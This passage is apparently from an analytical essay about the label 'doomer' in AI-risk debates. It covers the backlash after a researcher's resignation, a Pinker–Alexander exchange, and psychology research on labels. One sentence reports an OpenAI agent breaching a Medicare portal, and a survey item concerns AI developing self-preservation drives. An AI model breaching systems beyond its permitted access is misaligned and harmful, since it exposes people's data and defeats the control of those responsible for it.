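Gizmodo directed the accusation at AI executives instead. Under a headline about AI doomers "playing with fire", it noted that the executives now telling everyone to calm down had themselves warned that their products might destroy the world. It argued that these warnings had been as much a sales tactic as an earnest prediction.

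### The backlash after Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because he feared AI could kill everyone. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million people, and that audience kept growing. Within days, well-known figures on the technology right were attacking people who warn about AI.

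*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) is the closest thing to a count of the word's use. With the help of AI tools, Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts by keyword search, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One dismissed effective altruism as a "doomer cult". Another tied AI safety to the "woke left". At least one was a policy argument, that existing liability law could take the place of new regulation. Posts in all nine categories spiked immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the AI industry, its political groups or the White House, but some had no known ties to the industry, and a few belonged to people on the left who think warnings of extinction are industry hype.

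Johnston's data show that "doomer" was part of a large hostile campaign. They can't show what share of all posts about Coxon were hostile, because Johnston searched for hostile themes and then studied the accounts that pushed them. The timing suggests that the word did not provoke the hostility, since people had used it for years and the surge followed a resignation that made regulation more likely.

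President Trump's part in the backlash supports this, because he could be as scornful as anyone in Johnston's collection without the word "doomer". The headline of Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) includes "Trump's war on AI doomers", but the words Basu quotes from Trump are "hoax" and "sick conspiracy". Trump put the fear of AI in the same category as the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

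Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, calls Jacob Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who went into the industry with his mind made up (*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, 2026). He points to a 2021 fellowship at a London college for people who want to change politics, and to a 2022 scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation that supports effective altruism. Goertzel admits that the exact sum is now gossip, because the records no longer seem to be public, and grants that Coxon is technically skilled and apparently sincere.

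Part of this is relevant, because the popular version of the story was that the work itself had frightened an ordinary programmer. If Coxon already held these fears before taking the job, his resignation is weaker evidence that the companies' work would alarm a neutral observer. The scholarship has no bearing on whether the fears are justified. Goertzel addresses that question elsewhere in the piece by briefly describing the reasons effective altruists give for fearing AGI, but most of the article is about Coxon's connections. Bloom predicted this shift from arguments to people, although a critic who never used the word "doomer" could have written the same biography.

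Later that month, a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Its author, a Trump political adviser, wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline". Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that Trump's allies were presenting Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism". Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also called for slower development of AI. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was an easy target because of his politics as well as his focus on safety, and one senior official had called him "a little too weird" for Trump. The accusation of doomerism in this case depended at least as much on a person's associations as on any forecast.

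### Critics who argued with the doomers

Others have used the word in longer arguments. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, starts from an incident in which an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal. Korman contends that the real danger from AI is mundane incidents like this one, and that the companies make it worse by fixating on a coming machine god. Korman blames people at companies like OpenAI, whereas Lehane, who works at OpenAI, had blamed doomers for stirring up hatred of the industry. The article's web address contains the phrase "the doomers are the risk". If that was an earlier headline, someone replaced a statement about people with one about an idea without weakening the argument.

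The exchange between Pinker and Alexander, which mixed argument with personal grievance, began on 20 September, when Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. Alexander accused him of making or helping to spread the claims that people fear AI only because they are male and that they can't be trusted because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), he denied ever calling Alexander names, maintained that most "doomer scenarios" were preposterous, and asked Alexander not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person.

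Pinker argues that the scenarios treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans, an argument that needs no grander theory of intelligence. He added that Pinker had doubted further progress at each stage since 2019. In 2022, for instance, Pinker guessed that larger models would keep failing at simple sums like adding one trophy to two, which GPT-4 later did easily.

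Pinker's record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust any claim that AI is about to stop improving. It doesn't settle the point about experiments, because a system much cleverer than any human might still have to wait for laboratory results. The word "doomer" did not prevent the two men from discussing the substance of the forecast. Both of them applied it to scenarios. When Alexander quoted Pinker's argument, he supplied the missing subject by adding "Doomer scenarios have" in square brackets.

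Alexander was angry anyway, calling Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and joking that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. But he had been offended by remarks about his side's sex, habits and sanity, all more personal than "doomer". Bloom's theory suggests that a label for people hinders argument. In this quarrel "doomer" was applied to ideas, and other kinds of insult hindered the argument.

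Reporters also use the word without apparent malice. Basu's headline uses it as a short name for the people Trump was attacking, and the news guides use "doomers" and "boosters" as a pair. The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* (2026) uses the older word "doomsayer", which is not much kinder. Some people call themselves doomers, though often with a qualification. Alexander's 2023 post implied that he was a doomer to some degree, and the blogger with the "coming-out post" had been one until he changed his mind. These examples fit Bloom's impression that few people wholeheartedly adopt the name, but two bloggers are a small sample.

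### Boosters, TESCREALists and effective altruists

"Booster" is also an unwelcome label, with some of the same faults as "doomer". *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* uses it for "extreme optimists" and lists Andreessen, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the investor Reid Hoffman among them. Euronews's pairing extends it to Huang, whose company sells the chips. The word also suggests that the people it describes are promoting something, which casts doubt on their motives before anyone has examined their reasons. People who want faster development have chosen their own name, "e/acc", which the Beff Jezos account displayed in its title.

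"TESCREAL" comes from critics of both camps. As Mathur explains in *P(doom)* (2026), the philosopher Émile P. Torres and Timnit Gebru coined it in 2023 for a series of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. It is better defined than "doomer", since the letters spell out what it covers, and it implies a historical claim, that these movements grew from shared traditions and assumptions. Bloom's other complaints all apply to it, because outsiders invented it and it sorts people by a set of beliefs that few of them hold in full. Mathur's examples of prominent voices in these circles include Yudkowsky and Altman, who disagree about whether anyone should be building superintelligent AI.

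The recent history of "effective altruist" is more awkward for Bloom, who had cited it in the comment thread as a name that people chose for themselves. Mathur reports that on 16 September 2026 an X account linked to the US Department of War declared that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". The White House memo portrayed the movement as a fringe, cultish collective. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some critics accused the administration of using the movement to distract from growing public concern about AI. Anthropic has been distancing itself from the name. Its president, Daniela Amodei, told an interviewer in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Effective altruists picked a flattering name and defined it themselves, and their opponents still turned it into an accusation. The same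 could happen to a politer substitute for "doomer" if the people it named became as important a political target.

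## What surveys and experiments say about labels

No published survey or experiment appears to have tested the word "doomer" itself. An easy test to design would show everyone the same argument, attribute it to "an AI doomer" for half of them and to "someone who thinks extinction likely" for the rest, and compare how convincing each half finds it. The closest existing work is an informal poll by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys experts about AI, but its questions were about arguments for AI risk, not labels. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the poll's four rounds of questions to the American public. The pollsters found the results "very confusing".

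But psychologists have tested how people react to other labels, including "carrot-eater", "voter" and "conspiracy theory". Some of their results support Bloom's argument and others count against it.

### Nouns and fixed traits

Bloom's claim that "doomer" makes a belief look like a fixed property of the person has a parallel in child psychology. In 1999 Susan Gelman and Gail Heyman published *Carrot-Eaters and Creature-Believers*, an experiment with 115 children aged five and seven. The children learned about imaginary people such as Rose, who eats a lot of carrots. Half then heard a noun ("She is a carrot-eater") and half heard a verb ("She eats carrots whenever she can"). The children who heard nouns judged the characteristics significantly more stable over time and across situations, even though "whenever she can" already suggests a strong habit.

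"She is a doomer" and "she thinks AI will probably kill everyone" differ in much the same way. But the participants were young children, and no one was using the label in an argument with Rose.

Adults may rely on labels more than children do. *Carrot Eaters or Moving Heads* compared how adults and children aged four and five classified imaginary animals when the label indicated one category and a conspicuous moving head indicated another. Grabmeier reported in a press release for Ohio State University that about 90% of the children went by the head. Among the adults, 37% went by the label, 31% went by the head, and the rest gave mixed answers. The gap between adults and children widened when the researchers replaced the invented names "flurp" and "jalet" with "meat-eater" and "carrot-eater".

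Other researchers told adults and children about an imaginary group called Zarpies. Both adults and children who heard general statements about Zarpies became more likely to think the group's traits were inborn, for example that Zarpies are born loving to eat flowers. Sentences that begin "Doomers believe" are also general statements about a group. But adults who follow the AI debate know far more about the people in it than the participants knew about Zarpies, so the effect is probably weaker there.

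These experiments support Bloom's preference for full descriptions over names. They also count against "AI pessimist," one of his substitutes, because it is a noun like "doomer" and would presumably make the forecast look just as permanent.

### The "be a voter" experiments

The studies of children and Zarpies measured what people think of someone else. Bloom also worried that people who get the label might come to treat their forecast as a commitment. *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self* (Bryan, Walton and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known evidence that a noun can change the behaviour of the person it describes. Shortly before an election, registered voters took a ten-question online survey that used either the noun "voter" or the verb "vote". Official records showed that the noun raised turnout by 11 to 14 percentage points.

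In *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020) compared the results of Bryan's 2008 and 2009 tests with those of three much larger, later tests that Gerber had run with various colleagues.

| Election | People compared | Turnout with the verb | Change with the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 | 88 | 82% | +14 points |
| New Jersey, 2009 | 214 | 79% | +11 points |
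| Primaries in three states, 2014 | 4,468 | 31% | −1 point |
| Three governors' races and a mayoral race, 2015 | 3,078 | 44% | −2 points |
| Presidential election in seven states, 2016 | 1,678 | 79% | −3 points |

None of the three negative results is statistically distinguishable from zero. The positive results come from very small samples. If the two groups in California were about equal in size, 14 points amounted to about six people.

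Bryan objected that the 2014 primaries were too dull for anyone to care about being a voter. Gerber and colleagues therefore ran the last test on the day before the 2016 presidential election, and again found no benefit, even in closely fought states. The standard error was two points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −6.5 to +1.3 points, far below Bryan's estimates. Bryan, Yeager and O’Brien (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, argued that people who repeat an experiment make so many choices that they can easily get a false negative while appearing rigorous. The warning is fair, but it applies less to the 2016 test because Gerber's team fixed the design and analysis in advance. Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026), in *Big if true*, are also sceptical of the broader idea that trivial cues can easily manipulate voters.

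So the better evidence goes against the idea that a noun quickly changes what people do, but it is less clear what this implies for "doomer". A single survey exposes people to a noun far less than years of hearing friends and opponents use it. People also generally like to think of themselves as voters, whereas few want to be doomers. Even Bryan expected nouns to work only for identities that people want. In National Geographic's *The power of nouns*, he said he had also tried to discourage waste with unflattering nouns such as "energy hog", but had not yet succeeded. If unflattering nouns did work, people who heard "doomer" might become less willing to accept the forecast, rather than more attached to it. That would still distort their judgement, but in the opposite direction from the one Bloom feared.

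### Identity and reasoning

Bloom took from Graham the idea that people reason badly about anything that is part of their identity. The law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues tested something close to this on 1,111 American adults, in work they first circulated in 2013. Some participants saw invented results from a trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse, while of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The patients did better without the cream, since 84% of those who didn't use it improved, compared with 75% of those who did, but the large number 223 makes it look effective.

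Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime figures from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Kahan's team also swapped the headings, so that the ban sometimes appeared to work and sometimes appeared to fail. With the skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better whichever answer was right. With the gun ban, their skill helped much more when the right answer suited their politics. Liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed most when they were good with numbers, a pattern Kahan called "motivated numeracy".

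Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Partisans often interpret the figures better when the answer suits them, but it is doubtful that skill with numbers reliably makes this bias worse. Part of the effect may also come from prior beliefs rather than political loyalty. Someone who already has reasons to think that gun bans reduce crime may sensibly double-check a table that suggests otherwise.

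The experiment makes Graham's theory more plausible for strong identities, but it provides little evidence about whether a nickname can create one. The participants had been liberals or conservatives long before the experiment, and the experimenters didn't give them a label. A forecast about AI may also matter much less to people than their politics, although someone who has built a career and a circle of friends around AI risk could be just as attached to their forecast.

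Worry about AI has since become more partisan in the United States. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would cause the end of humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Bloom feared this kind of sorting into tribes, but it follows an older political division, and the poll can't show whether any label contributed. Concern among conservatives barely changed, even as prominent figures on the technology right mocked people who warn about AI. The mockery may have prevented a rise, or it may have made no difference.

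Bloom also thought tribes would make it harder for people to change their minds. In a survey of AI experts, Field asked each participant to read one of four short texts, which ranged from an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell to a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions much. Field suggests some participants may have been defensive. A simpler explanation is that a few minutes of reading seldom changes an expert's view of their own field.

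Estimates changed more after a longer event with a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who estimated the risk before and after a public lecture event at Harvard. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%. So people with high estimates can still revise them. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and the estimates moved further in the direction the audience already leaned. The change could reflect good arguments or the social pressure that Bloom described.

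### Dismissive labels and belief

Bloom's impression of how people use "doomer" matches earlier findings about the phrase "conspiracy theory". Wood's *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* describes research on online comments, which found that people mostly applied the phrase to views they opposed. Very few applied it to their own views, even among those who thought the US government had carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001.

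In the first of two experiments, published in 2016, Wood asked 150 Americans how likely various claims were, calling them "conspiracy theories" for some participants and "ideas" for others. On a five-point scale, speculative claims averaged 2.46 under either name. Real conspiracies from American history, such as the government's mind-control experiments, averaged 3.34 as "conspiracy theories" and 3.23 as "ideas", a difference that could be due to chance.

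People might already have made up their minds about these claims, so Wood then showed 802 Americans a news article about an invented Canadian scandal, in which the governing party was accused of funding its campaign with public money. The headline referred to either "conspiracy theories" or "corruption allegations". On a seven-point scale, participants rated the accusations 4.81 on average with the first headline and 4.89 with the second. The difference was again not significant, although the sample was large enough to have a good chance of revealing even a small effect. Wood had expected the label to reduce belief, which makes the result more credible.

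This finding is evidence against the fear that a dismissive label will by itself persuade an audience to reject a claim. The psychologist Karen Douglas and her team have suggested that people call an idea a conspiracy theory because they already find it unbelievable, PsyPost (2022) reported. If "doomer" works similarly, the word is more a sign of disbelief than a cause of it, and persuading people to stop using the word would not change their opinion of AI risk.

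Critics of Wood's conclusion later found a larger effect with harsher wording. They asked 1,000 American adults how strongly they believed, on a scale from 0 to 10, that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone in assassinating John F. Kennedy. Answers averaged 6.25 when the question didn't mention conspiracy theories, and 6.22 when it called the belief a "conspiracy theory" in scare quotes and said it was justified. The average fell to 4.78 when the question called the belief "unjustified" and "just another conspiracy theory".

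The label may not have caused this large drop. The harshest version also told participants that the belief was unjustified, and it required them to reject the statement to express belief in a conspiracy, whereas the other versions required them to accept it. Some people tend to agree with any survey statement, which would produce a difference in the same direction. At most, the experiment suggests that open scorn, such as posting "just another doomer" on X, can influence people where a bare label doesn't.

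More importantly for Bloom's argument, the same critics argued that a label can do harm without changing what anyone believes. It can lower a speaker's standing, or discourage people from admitting in public to a view they hold in private. An anonymous questionnaire won't detect either effect. Bloom's practical complaint was that people who feel ridiculed stop contributing to a healthy discussion, and Wood's experiments didn't test that.

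Another difference is that Wood attached the label to claims, while "doomer" usually attaches to people. Labels for people can affect how others judge them. Wood cites research in which trainee teachers judged a pupil's behaviour more harshly after hearing that the pupil had a diagnosis such as attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. But a diagnosis gives a teacher some real information, so this research doesn't cleanly test the effect of a mocking name.

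### Adopting an insult

Bloom accepted that people might neutralise "doomer" by adopting it. In 2013 Adam Galinsky and colleagues published ten experiments on this process in *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels*. People who called themselves by a derogatory name for their group felt more powerful afterwards, and observers saw them and their group as more powerful too. Users and observers then judged the name less negatively. The effect occurred with derogatory names such as "queer" but not with plain descriptions such as "woman". People were also more willing to use such a name for themselves when their group had power, but their power as individuals made no difference.

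In *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets*, Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues (2023) repeated part of this work with 158 gay men and extended it. Each man recalled an occasion when he had used a homophobic epithet about himself, or when another gay man or a heterosexual man had used one about him. On a seven-point scale of negativity, the epithets averaged 4.3 when the men used them about themselves, 3.9 when another gay man did and 6.3 when a heterosexual man did. The pattern was similar in a second study of 99 gay men who had experienced all three situations.

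The occasions differed in hostility as well as in who was speaking. In the first study, 85% of the incidents with heterosexual men involved an insult or attack, compared with 11% of those in which the men had labelled themselves. An epithet may have felt milder simply because the occasion was friendlier. Bianchi and colleagues also did not test whether outsiders become less hostile, which they consider the sign that reappropriation has fully succeeded.

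If these results carry over, people who fear AI could make "doomer" somewhat less hurtful by using it among themselves. It is unknown whether strangers on X would then mean it more kindly. The comparison is also loose, because sexual orientation is not a forecast that people are expected to reconsider when new evidence arrives.

That difference matters for Bloom's objection that "doomer" would name an identity even if people used it in a friendly way. Bianchi and colleagues cite earlier findings that people who apply a derogatory name to themselves identify more strongly with their group. That solidarity may benefit a minority facing discrimination, but it is the harm Bloom predicted for people trying to keep an open mind about a probability.

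### Two camps or a range of opinion

Habryka defended the word's use in Berkeley by saying that it referred to a real cluster of views. Field's survey offers some support. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field identifies two worldviews: AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

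*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes these as "two polarized camps", but that goes further than the data. Field found that people who agreed with one statement in a worldview tended to agree with the others. Height and weight are also correlated, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy camp and a short, light one. Some of the correlations in Field's diagram of linked beliefs are also weak, as low as 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

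The answers themselves look more like a spread. Agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks averaged 3.13, near the middle of the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.19. The standard deviation would have been about 2 if half the experts had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, and 1.41 if equal numbers had chosen each point. So the experts weren't concentrated at the extremes, although two moderate camps around 2 and 4 would fit the figures.

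At least 20% of the experts must also have held views from both sides, since 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Most of Field's sample would come close to being doomers on the loosest definition Bloom heard at the party.

AI safety researchers were the one distinctive group. They averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But there were at most about ten of them, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. On whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, they averaged 3.71, not far above the academics' 3.35. None of the nine statements was about a fast takeoff, so the survey can't show whether the beliefs associated with MIRI all occur together.

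Field didn't report anyone's p(doom), and the published figures don't show two camps. The estimates in *The Economics of p(doom)* run from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Hinton, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky, but these are well-known people who chose to state a number, so they may not be typical. AI Impacts has surveyed far more researchers, and half of them gave a probability of 5% or more to human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Field reports that roughly 40% gave a probability of more than 10% to a catastrophic outcome. These shares show that worry is common, but only the full distribution could show whether there is a gap between the worried and the unworried.

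Both surveys may also have missed sceptics. Field acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He declined after reading the questions, telling Scientific American that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He used "doomer" to criticise the survey's wording, and the criticism was reasonable, since people who reject a question's premise may not answer it.
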